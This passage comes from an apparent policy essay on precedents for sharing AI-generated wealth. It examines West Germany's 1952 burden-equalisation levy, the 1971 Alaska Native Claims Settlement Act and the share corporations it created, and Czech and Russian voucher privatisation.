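Because the payments were fixed in marks, the public also had no share in the post-war boom. Hauser explains that a state can instead divide the property itself, for example by making a company's shareholders hand over part of their shares. A fund that held a tenth of West German industry in 1952 would have grown with it. A levy fixed in money would likewise miss most of a large AI windfall. But a fixed sum was easier for owners to accept, since they knew from the start that they would keep everything their property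 earned beyond it.

### What claimants received

From 1948 to 1952 politicians argued over whether to compensate people in proportion to what they had lost, so that a ruined manufacturer would receive far more than a ruined shop assistant, or according to what each person needed to make a new start. The law combined the two principles. It paid compensation for lost property on a sliding scale that replaced small losses more fully than large ones, and it added pensions, maintenance payments and cheap loans for building homes or starting businesses.

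On a hypothetical scale of this kind, the state would replace all of the first 5,000 marks of a loss, a quarter of the next 45,000 and 5% of anything above that.

| Loss (marks) | Compensation (marks) | Share replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 100% |
| 50,000 | 16,250 | 33% |
| 1,000,000 | 63,750 | 6% |

Before the war the richest of these three people had 200 times as much as the poorest, and after compensation he has about 13 times as much. So graduated compensation redistributes wealth among the victims as well as from owners to victims. It still gives more to people who used to be rich, which is why Hauser describes the law as partly restoring the old social order in a weakened form.

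Many claimants were too old to start again. In January 1972, 505,666 people were still drawing war-damage pensions or regular aid, and four-fifths of them were expellees, according to the *Lastenausgleich* tables in the official statistical yearbook. By January 1979 the number had fallen to about 296,000. Hauser thinks recipients spent most of these payments on living costs, so they did little to rebuild wealth.

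The number of people eligible for compensation kept growing after 1952. Parliament amended the law more than 30 times. From 1969 it covered people who had fled communist East Germany, and ethnic Germans from Eastern Europe went on arriving and claiming for decades. The levy had been fixed in 1952 and could not cover the additional claims. The capital levy, including the emergency levy, raised DM 42 billion over its lifetime, while the federal and state governments had added about DM 61 billion by 2001. Ordinary budgets therefore supplied nearly 60% of the combined total, although the levy was collected earlier, when a mark bought more. Until the late 1970s the state governments drew much of their contribution from the yearly wealth tax, so the wealthy also paid part of the subsidies. The expellees helped to fund their own compensation through their taxes.

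### Proving the loss of a farm

Expellees who had left farms in Silesia or East Prussia with a suitcase seldom had the deeds. The land registers, if they had survived, were in another country, often behind a hostile border. Strictly requiring documents would have excluded most of the people the law was meant to help.

A separate 1952 law governed how losses were established. Claimants applied to an equalisation office where they now lived, and could support their claims with saved papers and witnesses, such as former neighbours or employees. The office could consult a home information office (*Heimatauskunftstelle*), which covered a single region of origin and drew on people who had lived there. They could say whether a family had farmed in a certain village, how large the farm was and how good its soil. Where no tax value had survived, officials worked out a substitute from details like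 these. The work was slow, and the state paid interest to people who had to wait, which came to nearly DM 10 billion by the late 1970s.

The yearbook's 1980 *Lastenausgleich* tables show that by the end of 1979 the offices had established almost six million property losses for expellees, worth 35.6 billion Reichsmarks. They had also established 1.7 million losses from war damage in the west, worth 12.5 billion Reichsmarks, and accepted 7.4 million claims for lost household goods.

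The number of false or inflated claims is uncertain. The official figures record the losses that offices accepted but don't measure how accurate they were. The average farm or forestry loss was only about 7,000 marks in tax value, so it is unlikely that many claimants invented estates, despite the West German joke that every refugee had once owned a manor. Many could still have added a few hectares to their farms.

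In Japan's land committees, neighbours had opposing interests in the same field, so a false statement by one would harm another. Former neighbours from Silesia had no such reason to contradict each other, because strangers were paying and a witness might soon need a witness too. But the home information offices could compare claims from the same village, and people who had to vouch for many farms there would find it hard to exaggerate the size of them all. The sliding scale also reduced the gain from exaggerating large losses. On the invented scale above, someone who had lost 50,000 marks and claimed to have lost 100,000 would gain only 2,500. Small owners had more to gain from exaggerating, since the state replaced small losses almost in full.

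### Why owners accepted it

Expellees and bombed-out families had enough votes to influence policy. In 1950 a new party of expellees won 23% of the vote in the northern state of Schleswig-Holstein, where refugees were especially numerous. The larger parties had to compete for these voters, and also worried that millions of people without property might turn to extremists.

The Bundestag, West Germany's parliament, gave the bill to a special committee, which finished its draft in March 1952 after 116 meetings. The committee reported that the bill mattered greatly both to victims who had waited for years and to owners who would carry a heavy burden for 30 years. Members still disagreed at the third and final reading, where they proposed dozens of amendments and held a roll-call vote on the clause that created the levy.

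The law looks like a trade in which victims' groups got the rate they wanted and owners got nearly everything else that determined what they would actually pay. Victims' groups had called for owners to give up half or more of the wealth that had survived, and the law set the rate at 50%. Owners got low valuations, decades to pay and little interest. They could also deduct part of their payments from income tax and the outstanding debt from wealth tax, and those who paid off the levy early received a large discount. Albers and colleagues credit this design with making such a large tax politically and economically feasible. It also let both sides tell their supporters they had won, because the rate was easier to understand than the concessions.

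Anyone who emigrated had to pay the present value of all remaining instalments of the levy at once. Owners also challenged the levy in court. In 1961 the Constitutional Court struck down the rule that assessed married couples jointly without doubling their allowance. But in a 1963 ruling published by Haufe, the Federal Fiscal Court held that the levy was not an expropriation under the constitution, and that foreigners with property in Germany also had to pay it.

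The German case bears on whether democracies can impose capital levies at all. In a well-known 1989 survey, the economist Barry Eichengreen found that such levies had mostly failed, and that the clear success was in occupied Japan. But *Taxing Wealth and Enrichment* (2026), a study of France's 1945 levy, points out that the survey left out the West German law, which historians widely regard as a success. West Germany was not yet fully sovereign in 1952, but the Allies had not asked for the levy. Its parliament imposed it on owners who were by then recovering and had plenty of influence.

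This is encouraging for anyone who hopes that voters will demand a share of AI wealth. But parliament acted after the losses, when the victims knew who they were and could organise. An early transfer of AI wealth would need the same pressure from people who have not yet lost anything.

### The effect on inequality

The share of private wealth held by the richest 1% of households fell by almost 11 percentage points between 1934 and 1952. Albers and colleagues estimated how much of this was due to the levies. Owners could deduct their outstanding instalments from their taxable wealth, so the debts appear in the tax statistics for 1953. Without these debts, the top 1% would have held about three points more. War destruction and the dismantling of factories explain another three points or so of the fall.

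This calculation treats the whole debt as a loss suffered in 1952, although growth later made it much easier to bear. It also leaves out any effect on investment. Capital was scarce, and Albers and colleagues are sure that the levy reduced investment to some extent, which could have changed the distribution of wealth in later years. Still, the top 1%'s share of wealth did not recover, and stayed at around 24% until reunification in 1990. In the journal version, *Wealth and its Distribution in Germany, 1895–2021*, Albers, Bartels and Schularick (2026) name post-war taxation among the great equalisers of twentieth-century Germany.

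The poorer half of the population gained little lasting wealth, and in 1978, a year before the last instalments, it owned about 5% of the total. The law took wealth from the top, but much of the money paid for rent, food and furniture. The law should probably be judged by one of its main aims, settling the expellees into West German life. Hauser calls it an unreserved success by that measure, and Bach credits it with contributing to the young republic's political stability. Hughes sees the dispute as part of a larger change, in which people who had accepted a dictatorship came to accept parliamentary democracy. But expellees still hadn't caught up with other West Germans by the end of the 1950s, and the historians Hauser quotes on this point believe the economic boom helped them more than the law did. In a stagnant economy, the instalments would have stayed heavy and there would have been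 fewer jobs for the newcomers.

### A precedent for later levies

German politicians bring up the law whenever the state faces a large, sudden bill. After reunification, President Richard von Weizsäcker suggested drawing on private wealth to help the former East Germany, but supporters of a levy never had a majority in parliament, and Germany paid for reunification mainly in other ways. Many former owners got their land and buildings back, and Hauser finds that this restored old fortunes much more than the 1952 law had.

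During the Covid pandemic, the Left party proposed a levy that copied the 1952 law's use of instalments. It would have charged 10% to 30% on personal wealth above €1 million or €2 million, payable over 20 years. Bach estimated that the main version would raise between €338 billion and €501 billion, and that collecting it would cost 2% to 3.5% of the revenue. Wealth would have been valued as of 1 January 2020, a date already past, so that nobody could move assets to avoid the levy.

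The levy proposed by the Left party resembles the 1952 one less closely than it may seem. The 1952 levy started at wealth of little more than a year's average earnings, while the Left's would have started at about 25 years' worth. Opponents also rightly object that the old levy was meant to compensate particular people for particular losses, not to repair the budget. In 1952 the government had little debt, and its budget was not in crisis.

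Bach has since grown doubtful about the politics of wealth taxes. In a 2025 talk, *Welches Steueraufkommen ist für verschiedene Vermögensteuermodelle zu erwarten?*, he said that campaigns for them tend to fade, partly because middle-class voters are unsure whether they would have to pay. In 1952, by contrast, more than a third of the population could reasonably expect to receive a payment.

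## The Alaska Native settlement of 1971: land and company shares

The Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act (ANCSA), which President Nixon signed on 18 December 1971, gave Alaska's indigenous peoples about 44 million acres, roughly an eighth of the state, and $962.5 million in return for ending their claims to the rest of the state. The land and most of the money went to new business corporations. Each person on an official roll received 100 shares in a regional corporation, and most received another 100 in a village corporation.

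The Alaska settlement is a closer precedent for sharing AI wealth early than the programmes in Japan and West Germany, which redistributed existing wealth. Alaska Natives received their shares six years before the state's large new oil field began to produce.

### Why Congress settled

When the United States bought Alaska from Russia in 1867, it left Native land rights unresolved. The Statehood Act of 1958 let the new state choose more than 100 million acres of federal land, and officials began choosing places where Native people hunted and fished. Native groups filed protests covering most of Alaska. In 1966 they formed the Alaska Federation of Natives, and Interior Secretary Stewart Udall stopped transferring land to the state until Congress dealt with the claims.

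Two years later oil companies found a huge field at Prudhoe Bay, on the Arctic coast. They needed an 800-mile pipeline to the port of Valdez, and the route crossed land that Native villages claimed. In 1970 a federal judge barred the government from issuing a permit for one stretch of it. The oil companies and the state now had good reason to want a quick settlement. Stricker (2017), in *Alaska Native Regional Corporation 2017 Review*, describes the Act as a way to settle the claims and allow the pipeline to go ahead. *Regional Alaska Native Corporations* (2012), a report by GAO, the audit agency of Congress, adds that the Act let Alaska's energy help to relieve a national shortage.

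Alaska Natives made up less than a fifth of the state's population, so they could not have won the settlement by voting, the way West Germany's expellees won theirs. Their bargaining power came from a legal claim that could delay a project other people badly wanted. Most citizens have no comparable claim on an AI company's chips or data centres.

Alaska Natives also gave up an open-ended claim for a fixed sum, before anyone knew how much oil would flow or what it would sell for. The bills that the Alaska Federation of Natives backed in 1971 offered 60 million acres, $500 million and a permanent share of the mineral revenue from the land Alaska Natives surrendered (Schutt 2016, *ANCSA Section 7(i)*). Congress cut the land and raised the cash, but it capped the share of mineral revenue at $500 million, which was part of the $962.5 million settlement. Prudhoe Bay stayed with the state.

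### The roll

The law required the Interior Secretary to list, within two years, every Native person alive on 18 December 1971. The U.S. Code made the Secretary's decisions on eligibility final. It defined a Native as a US citizen with at least one-quarter Alaska Indian, Eskimo or Aleut ancestry. People who could not prove their ancestry also qualified if a Native village regarded them as Native and a village had regarded their mother or father as Native.

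The Bureau of Indian Affairs paid regional Native organisations to carry out the enrolment. It advertised in newspapers and on radio and television around the world, made a film about the Act, and expected to enrol about 80,000 people. The roll held 80,239 names at the end of 1982, after officials had reopened it to latecomers. The forecast and the roll could both have been wrong in the same direction, but the match makes a very large number of omissions or false claims less likely.

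Each region's cash depended on how many people it enrolled, so the regional organisations had a strong incentive to search hard for their own members and little to reject doubtful ones. Because the total sum was fixed, each extra person enrolled in one region reduced the money for the others.

Most of the known mistakes left people out. Five regional corporations later voted to issue shares to people who had missed enrolment. Five communities in the south-east (Haines, Ketchikan, Petersburg, Tenakee and Wrangell) got no local corporation and no land, although their people could hold shares in the regional one. The House of Representatives passed a bill to correct this in June 2026 (Alaska Native News, *House Passes H.R. 41, Advancing Recognition for Five Southeast Alaska Native Communities*, 2026). A Senate committee approved its own version the next month (Alaska Native News, *Landless Bill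 Advances from Senate Committee*, 2026).

Alaska Natives living outside the state could vote to form a thirteenth regional corporation. The Interior Department decided the vote had failed, but a federal court ordered it to create the corporation, criticising the department's "bureaucratic inconsistency" and "lassitude". The 4,426 shareholders got cash but no land and no part of the other regions' resource revenue. The corporation went bankrupt in 1986, paid dividends only twice, of 11 and 50 cents a share, and has been largely insolvent since 2007. Volunteers who tried to revive it told GAO that most voters had not understood what they were choosing.

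### Born a day too late

A child born on 19 December 1971 received nothing, even if older brothers and sisters received shares. Joe Nelson, who chaired the board of Sealaska, the south-eastern regional corporation, was an original shareholder, but his younger sister was not. Native News Online reported that he called the cutoff date arbitrary.

Younger people could inherit shares, but often only a few. Alaska Public Media's *ANCSA made only Natives born before December 1971 corporate shareholders* (2021) describes Gatten, a man in the Arctic town of Utqiagvik. He had ten shares in the village corporation from his mother. The corporation offered house plots to its original shareholders, so he did not qualify. He had inherited two plots from his grandparents, but no road reached them. When he tried to exchange one, the only plots on offer were beside the town's sewage lagoon.

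In 1988 Congress allowed corporations, with their shareholders' approval, to issue new shares to Natives born after the cut-off, and a 1992 amendment extended this to those Natives' descendants, whatever their degree of ancestry. Issuing the shares would dilute existing owners' dividends for the benefit of people who had no vote. Executives at several corporations told GAO that their shareholders had been reluctant partly because they feared smaller dividends. The law added to the dilution because regions divide resource revenue according to the original roll, so a corporation that triples its membership gets no more of that money.

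Even so, most regional corporations eventually opened their rolls to people born later. Arctic Slope, on the northern coast, was the first, in 1989, and by 2012 five of the thirteen had followed suit or led the way. Half of the twelve based in Alaska had done so by 2022, according to Sealaska's *An Update for Ineligible Descendants* (2022), and nine now have, according to Alaska Business' *A Tradition*. Calista, the corporation for the Yukon-Kuskokwim delta, grew from 13,000 shareholders to 39,100, according to its *Board Message* (2025). Village corporations have been much slower. In 2021 only about a dozen of the roughly 200 corporations of all kinds had issued shares to people born later, according to Alaska Public Media.

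Shareholders were probably more generous than ordinary investors would have been because the newcomers were their children and grandchildren. Citizens asked to share their AI dividends with other people's children might vote differently.

Some corporations also admitted new shareholders without permanently diluting existing holdings. By 2012, all five that had admitted people born after the settlement had issued them shares that return to the corporation when the holder dies. The new shareholders' children must enrol for themselves, and no family accumulates a large block of these shares.

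In 2022 Sealaska dropped its one-quarter Native ancestry rule for people born after the cut-off. People born before the cut-off with less than one-quarter ancestry still cannot get new shares, because only Congress can change the original rule. A woman born in 1970 may therefore be ineligible while her niece, with less Native ancestry, qualifies.

### The ban on selling shares

The Act forbade shareholders to sell their shares for 20 years, until the end of 1991. They could leave shares to their heirs, but heirs who were not Native could not vote those shares. As the date approached, many people feared that outsiders would buy the corporations and the ancestral land with them. A Senate committee concluded that many shareholders still had too little business experience to sell on the open market without risking the loss of Native ownership. The 1988 law therefore extended the ban indefinitely,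 unless a corporation's shareholders voted to lift it. No regional corporation had done so by 2012.

Linxwiler (2007), in *ANCSA at 35*, notes how far this moved from the original plan, in which the corporations would issue shares once and people could sell them freely after 20 years. The corporations became closer to permanent membership schemes than to the ordinary companies Congress had expected.

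Growiec and colleagues want universal basic capital to follow a similar rule, with holdings that nobody can transfer. The Alaskan ban has stopped shareholders from selling what they received, whereas many citizens of Czechoslovakia and Russia quickly sold the shares they got in the 1990s. But it has also made the shares less useful to their owners. In 2010, six regional corporations reported net assets of $83 to nearly $1,000 a share. A holder of 100 shares therefore had $8,300 to nearly $100,000 on paper but could not sell the shares to pay a bill or start a business. Shareholders told GAO that this wealth had little real value to them.

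The ban on selling shares also weakens owners' influence over managers. Unhappy investors in an ordinary company can sell, which lowers its share price and puts pressure on its managers. These corporations have no share price, and Congress exempted them from federal securities laws while their shares stay off the market. They must send shareholders "substantially all the information" that a listed company would, but no federal agency checks that they do. GAO wanted to survey shareholder satisfaction, but the corporations refused to provide their shareholder lists. In 2010 the best-paid officer or director at one regional corporation received $2.5 million, while the highest figure at another was about $138,000. Shareholders had few ways to find out whether high pay was justified, though high pay alone does not prove elite capture.

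Owners can vote directors out, and sometimes do. At most of the regional corporations, half or fewer of the directors in 2001 were still serving in 2011. But candidates backed by the board usually won, and an independent candidate could spend thousands of dollars on postage to reach voters scattered across remote villages.

The strongest reason for banning share sales was that selling the company would have meant losing the land. Shares in an AI company aren't tied to land in this way, so a permanent ban on selling them would need a different justification, such as protecting poor shareholders or keeping votes widely spread.

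### Sharing revenue between regions

Regions with more people received more cash, which averaged about $12,400 per enrolled person across the settlement. Groups that had historically used more territory, and so were giving up more, received more land. Doyon, in the interior, was entitled to 1,350 acres per shareholder and Sealaska to 37. Village corporations own most of the surface, and the regional corporations own the minerals beneath it.

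Some regions had better prospects for oil and minerals than others. The Alaska Federation of Natives proposed in 1969 that each region keep half its mineral revenue and share the rest by population. In 1971 the House wanted to share all of it and the Senate half. They settled on sharing 70% of revenue from both timber and minerals, in section 7(i) of the Act. Schutt, who heads Doyon, thinks this compromise helped the Act to pass because it gave regions with poor land a reason to support it.

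Suppose Arctic Slope earns $100 million from oil. It had 3,738 of the 74,291 people enrolled in the twelve regions based in Alaska, and the twelve divide $70 million among them. The amount per enrolled person is then:

in every other region: $70 million ÷ 74,291 = $942

in Arctic Slope: $942 + ($30 million ÷ 3,738) = $8,968

Without the sharing rule, Arctic Slope would have had $26,752 per person and the other regions nothing. The rule narrows the gap a great deal but still leaves Arctic Slope with more than nine times as much per person as the other regions. Each regional corporation must also pass on half of what it receives from the others to its village corporations and to shareholders who belong to no village.

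The law covered revenue sharing in two sentences, which did not define "revenues" or explain which costs a corporation could deduct before sharing. *The Grand Compromise* (Schutt and Schutt, 2017) describes almost a decade of lawsuits, during which Sealaska and several other corporations held back payments because they did not know what they owed. In 1982 the twelve corporations signed a 121-page agreement. In 1989 Sealaska's board ordered the corporation to stop logging on its settlement land until the others agreed on how to value timber. A corporation that bears the costs of a project but keeps only about a third of the revenue needs clear rules on costs, or it may not develop the resource.

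The corporations shared $2.5 billion between 1982 and 2015. Sealaska, which had little land but valuable forests, was the main payer around 1980. Later it was Arctic Slope, which had paid out more than $1.7 billion by 2025, according to Alaska Business. In 1991 eight other corporations helped Calista avoid a likely bankruptcy, partly by letting it use its future revenue shares to back a bank loan.

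A government that gave different groups shares in different AI companies could use the same kind of revenue sharing to protect those whose companies failed. It would have to define the shared revenue at the start, when the companies have the least to lose by agreeing.

### Losses, rescues and dividends

Colt (2001), in *Alaska Natives and the "New Harpoon"*, calculates that the twelve regional corporations lost about $380 million in their own businesses between 1973 and 1993, or 80% of their original cash. He tested whether they had accepted losses to create jobs for shareholders. Such jobs were important at only three of the corporations, and the rest lost money without that benefit.

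Many of the corporations started with money but no particular business. They spent heavily on lawyers, engineers and other outside professionals, as Colt pointed out in an article on the history site of LPSD, an Alaskan school district. Land and cash often arrived late. In a survey in GAO's *Information on Alaska Native Corporations* (1983), 63 corporations reported a profit for 1982 and 44 reported a loss. At least two regional corporations later declared bankruptcy. The Alaska Permanent Fund, the state's oil fund and the model for the fund in Senator Sanders's bill, holds a wide spread of investments. Doing the same would have avoided the worst of these failures, though it would not have created local jobs either.

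Congress then rescued the Alaska Native corporations through the tax system. From 1986 to 1988, only they could sell their losses to profitable companies, which used the losses to reduce their own taxes. In GAO's example, a corporation sells timber for $10 that it had valued at $110 for tax purposes, then sells the $100 loss. At a tax rate of 34%, the buyer saves $34. Eleven regional corporations sold about $1.5 billion of losses for $425 million, or roughly $28 for each $100. At that price, the buyer in GAO's example would have kept about $6 of the $34. The public paid for both the corporations' proceeds and the buyers' gains through lost tax revenue.

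The $425 million was more than the corporations had lost in business over two decades. Congress had in effect paid much of the settlement twice. It later gave their subsidiaries special access to federal contracts, including contracts of any size without competition, and several corporations came to depend heavily on this work. The corporations' later success is therefore weak evidence of how a truly one-time transfer would have turned out.

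By 2010 the twelve had combined revenues of almost $8.2 billion, but what shareholders received varied enormously.

| Regional corporation | Original shareholders | Acres per original shareholder | Dividend on 100 shares, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arctic Slope | 3,738 | 1,340 | $6,426 |
| Cook Inlet | 6,264 | 385 | $3,542 |
| Doyon | 9,061 | 1,350 | $421 |
| Sealaska | 15,787 | 37 | $356 |
| Bering Straits | 6,333 | 360 | $235 |
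| Thirteenth | 4,426 | 0 | none |

Doyon and Arctic Slope had almost the same amount of land per person, but Arctic Slope paid 15 times as much. Over the ten years to 2010, someone with 100 shares received between $550 and about $60,000 in dividends, depending on the region, and typically between $3,400 and $10,000. That is useful income in villages where heating is expensive and jobs are scarce, but few people could have lived on it. Eleven corporations also made payments to elders. Village corporations pay dividends too. The one in Bethel announced $6.31 a share for December 2026, plus $450 for eligible elders (Erickson 2026, *Bethel Native Corporation announces annual shareholder distributions*).

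### Companies in place of tribes

The most serious criticism of the Act is that it replaced tribal ownership with corporate ownership. Congress said it wanted a settlement without reservations or "lengthy wardship and trusteeship". The Act revoked every Native reserve in Alaska but one and ended aboriginal hunting and fishing rights. *The U.S. Experience* (2006), an essay in the Vermont Law Review, treats the corporations as a means of assimilating Native economies into American capitalism. Thomas Berger, a former Canadian judge who held hearings in Alaskan villages in the 1980s, recommended transferring the land from the corporations to tribal governments.

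Some villages had tried to keep collective control from the start. The law let villages on former reserves take full title to that land if they gave up the cash and the regional shares, and several did. The people of Venetie, in the north-east, then transferred their land to their tribal government, which tried to tax a contractor building a school there. In 1998 the Supreme Court ruled that the land was no longer "Indian country", so the tribe could not tax the contractor. *Perspectives on Business and Economics, Vol. 40* emphasises that the ruling limits the power of Native institutions over settlement land, but argues that Alaska Natives have used the Act to advance tribal interests.

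Environmental critics object to what the corporations did with the land. *Here's Your Land, Now Make Money*, a 1991 National Wildlife Federation article, describes severe damage from logging, mining and oil development. It also blames corporate values for social problems, including a very high suicide rate among Native men, but that link is much harder to establish.

Defenders reply that the corporations gave Alaska Natives property that the government doesn't manage on their behalf. Many corporations give hunting, fishing and gathering a high priority on their land, and some pay for language camps and protect burial sites. At one regional corporation's zinc and lead mine, 55% of the workers were shareholders, but at most other subsidiaries the proportion was below 7%.

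Shareholders have moved the corporations some way towards what the critics wanted by refusing to let outsiders buy shares and, in most regions, basing membership on descent. But as shareholders they can only vote for directors, and they lack a tribe's power to govern its territory.

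## Shares for every citizen in Czechoslovakia and Russia, 1991–1995

In voucher privatisation, the state gives each citizen vouchers, or charges a token fee for them, and citizens exchange them for shares in state companies. After communist rule collapsed, Czechoslovakia and then Russia transferred a large part of their industry to private owners in this way. Nobody had to give up private property, because the state already owned the companies. Unlike Alaska Natives, Czechs and Russians could sell their shares, and Russians could also sell their vouchers.

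### The Czechoslovak bidding rounds

The managers of each large company first proposed how to privatise it, and anyone else could submit a rival plan. According to Filer and Hanousek's *Informational Content of Prices Set Using Excess Demand*, 1,664 companies in the Czech half of the country put some or all of their shares into the voucher scheme. On paper, these shares amounted to about a tenth of Czech national wealth.

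Every citizen over 18 could buy a booklet of 1,000 points for 1,000 crowns, about a week's average wage. The points could be used only to buy shares in the companies on offer. People could bid for themselves or, before the first round, assign their points to an investment fund in return for a stake in it. The first wave of bidding, in 1992, had five rounds. It covered 1,491 companies across the federation, according to *Using vouchers to privatize an economy* (Svejnar and Singer, 1994).

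1. The government published a price in points for every share. In the first round all shares cost 33.3 points, so a booklet bought 30 of them.
2. Citizens and funds stated how many shares they wanted in each company.
3. If they wanted fewer shares than were on offer, everyone got what they had asked for, and the rest went into the next round.
4. If demand exceeded supply by less than a quarter, individuals got everything they had asked for and the funds divided the remainder, as long as this gave the funds at least 80% of what they wanted.
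5. In all other cases nobody got any shares, and bidders kept their points for the next round.

Suppose a company offers 1,000 shares, of which individuals want 200 and funds want 1,000. The individuals get their 200 and the funds get the other 800, which is 80% of their request. If individuals want 300 and funds want 900, total demand is the same, but only 700 shares are left for the funds, or 78% of their request. Because this is below 80%, the company sells nothing and offers the shares again in the next round at a higher price.

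Between rounds, a pricing commission divided the unspent points by the unsold shares to get a new baseline price, which was 14.28 points in the second round. It set prices below the baseline for companies that had attracted little interest and above it for popular ones. The commission assumed that doubling a price would halve demand, so a company with four bids for every share would be priced at about four times the baseline. It could depart from these rules of thumb. In the second round, shares in regional bus companies cost 10 points and those in Prague's Palace Hotel cost 400. By the last round, prices ranged from 1.67 points to 1,000, the most that one citizen could spend.

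Filer and Hanousek compared the prices in points with stock exchange prices four months after trading began. In the first round, almost all the professional bidders knew which shares were underpriced. After two or three repricings, even the best-informed bidders could no longer find any. The prices in points explained 50–60% of the variation in later market prices, and companies' published accounts added less than five percentage points. The government had therefore found reasonable relative prices without paying anyone to value the companies. But good prices at the transfer couldn't protect shareholders from the people who ran the companies afterwards.

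The Czech Republic held a second wave after the federation split in 1993, while Slovakia eventually abandoned its second wave. About six million Czechs, three-quarters of those eligible, took part in each wave. When bidding ended in November 1994, more than 80% of Czech adults were shareholders, according to the Los Angeles Times (1994). The typical participant paid about $40 in a wave and received securities worth about $1,300, more than four months' wages.

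### Russia's vouchers and auctions

Russia issued every citizen, children included, one voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles for a fee of 25 roubles, about five US cents. Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny (1993), in *Privatizing Russia*, report that people had collected almost 97% of the vouchers by the end of January 1993. All three had advised Anatoly Chubais, the minister in charge of the programme, and their paper both describes and defends it.

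Before the public could bid for a company, its managers and workers chose one of three packages for themselves.

| Package | What insiders received | Share of companies choosing it by July 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Workers got 25% of the shares free but without votes, and top managers could buy 5% at a nominal price | 21% |
| 2 | Workers and managers could together buy 51%, with votes, at 1.7 times the book value of July 1992 | 78% |
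| 3 | Managers could buy up to 40% very cheaply if they promised that the company would not go bankrupt | 1% |

After a year or more of high inflation, the price in the second package was a small fraction of the assets' value. The first two packages let insiders buy another 5–10% on easy terms through an employee share plan.

The public then bid with vouchers for part of what was left, usually less than 30% of the company. Most bidders handed in a voucher and accepted however many shares it bought. On average a company offered 11,000 shares and received about 5,300 vouchers, so each voucher bought about two shares. A single bidder with one voucher would have received all 11,000. Managers who wanted the shares for themselves therefore had a reason to keep other people from hearing about the auction. The managers of the Hotel Minsk in central Moscow disguised the company's name, but the trick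 failed.

Officials auctioned 18 companies in December 1992 and 632 in June 1993. By June 1994 the government had collected about 126 million of the 148 million vouchers, according to The Moscow Times' *Chubais Promises Sale of 63 Top Firms* (1994). When the programme ended on 1 July, two-thirds of Russian industry was privately owned and 40 million Russians owned shares, according to Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny's later book, also called *Privatizing Russia*. More than 100 million people entitled to a voucher therefore did not become shareholders, though many were children.

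### Why reformers wanted speed and equal shares

Very few citizens could have afforded to buy the companies. In the first Czech wave, the shares on offer had a book value of about 35,000 crowns per participant, or roughly eight months' wages. A quick cash sale would have favoured foreigners, former officials and black-market traders. Communist-era accounts were a poor guide to what a company could earn in a market economy, so valuing thousands of companies one by one would have been slow and open to dispute. In *Voucher privatization* (1994), Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny argue that ordinary sales were politically infeasible in Eastern Europe and that politics largely determined how the programmes worked.

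Supporters of fast privatisation also feared that opponents would use any delay to organise. In *Let's Get Privatization Right This Time Around* (The Moscow Times, 2010), a former adviser to the Russian reformers recalls wanting vouchers as a counterweight to the state managers, and wanting to move before those managers had destroyed the companies. Boycko and colleagues add that freeing prices and cutting subsidies hurt many people at once, whereas free shares were a visible benefit. If privatisation went slowly, few voters would have received any shares by the next vote.

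Few people in Czechoslovakia bought booklets until the investment funds began to advertise heavily at the start of 1992. Millions then bought them, in large part because of the advertising. The party of Václav Klaus, the finance minister and the scheme's leading champion, won the Czech election that June.

Chubais won support in Russia mainly by making concessions to groups that could have blocked him. Workers and managers got cheap shares, and local governments got most of the proceeds from selling small shops. The central ministries got nothing and fought the programme throughout. The voucher was a compromise, according to The Moscow Times' *The Voucher* (1994). A 1991 law had promised citizens non-tradable privatisation cheques, while radical reformers wanted no cheques. Chubais accepted the cheques but made them tradable.

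The privatisation ministry's own polls found that by 1993 more than 60% of Russians supported privatisation and fewer than 20% opposed it. A song called "Wow! Wow! Voucher!" reached number five in the charts. In the referendum of April 1993, regions that had privatised more gave President Yeltsin more support, even after allowing for income and the size of the urban population. Boycko and colleagues think privatisation may have helped him to win, but they concede that regions keener on reform might have privatised faster and voted for Yeltsin anyway.

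### The Czech funds

In the first wave, 72% of Czech participants assigned their points to funds. The 25 largest management companies controlled 83% of those points, so they bid with about 60% of all points. The scheme was meant to create millions of owners, but in practice it gave a few dozen managers the decisive votes in much of Czech industry.

The most famous of them was Viktor Kožený, a Czech émigré in his late twenties who had studied at Harvard. His Harvard funds, which had no connection to the university, promised anyone who signed over a booklet at least ten times its price after a year and a day, before anyone knew which shares the funds would get. The average booklet bought shares later worth more than 30 times its price, so people who took a fixed payment of ten times their money gave the fund everything above that. Kožený later moved to the Bahamas, and in 2010 a Prague court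 convicted him in his absence of defrauding the funds' investors.

Funds could also charge 3% a year of the assets they managed, plus a one-time 2% for start-up costs. At these rates, the Harvard company could collect about $18 million for 1992, according to The Moscow Times' *Despite Appearances, Vouchers Are a Profitable Gamble*. Fees like these gave managers little reason to improve the companies they controlled. Suppose a fund holds 20% of a company, and its managers' work raises the company's value by 100. The fund gains 20, of which the managers collect 0.6 a year. If they instead get the company to sell a machine worth 100 to a business of their own for 10, they gain 90 at once, while the fund's investors lose 18 and the company's other shareholders lose 72.

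Czechs called this tunnelling, because it was like emptying a building from below while leaving it standing. David Ellerman, a World Bank economist, argued in *Voucher Privatization with Investment Funds* that the funds lacked the incentive, leverage, expertise and capital to restructure companies. He also asked who would oversee the funds. They were meant to watch company managers for millions of small shareholders, but those shareholders were just as badly placed to watch the funds.

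Shares in the funds traded well below the value of the companies they held. Filer and Hanousek think that people who had bid for themselves might therefore have done better than fund investors if they sold before 1998, even though the funds had bought better shares on average in the early rounds. In 1998 a new law began to force funds with large discounts to let investors withdraw their money, and fund investors who had waited until then generally did better than people who had bid for themselves.

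### Insider control in Russia

In Russia, most of the shares went to the companies' own managers and workers. Boycko and colleagues cite two surveys. One found that managers and workers owned 70% of the average privatised company, including 17% held by managers, while outside investors owned 14% and the state kept 16%. The other put the combined share of managers and workers at 61%. Together the surveys covered only 55 companies, and managers supplied the figures, but the results agree with what most companies had chosen in the table above.

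Workers owned most of the insiders' shares but rarely opposed their managers. Some managers threatened to dismiss workers who voted against them. Others rigged shareholder votes, physically threatened rivals at meetings, or refused to record outsiders' purchases in the company's share register. Buyers could not prove ownership without an entry in the register.

The auction prices reflected these risks. At the prices investors paid in vouchers, all of Russian industry was worth between $5 billion and $10 billion, about as much as one large American company. ZIL, a truck maker with 103,000 employees and a large plot of land in Moscow, was worth about $16 million. American manufacturers were worth about $100,000 per employee, compared with about $100 for Russian ones. Boycko and colleagues estimate that Russia's lower productivity might explain a tenfold gap, which leaves a hundredfold gap unexplained.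 They concluded that buyers expected workers, managers and the government to take about 99% of what should have belonged to shareholders.

This estimate is rough, since inflation and political turmoil also discouraged buyers. It still complicates the reformers' defence, because their own figures suggest that investors expected insiders to strip the value from the shares citizens were receiving.

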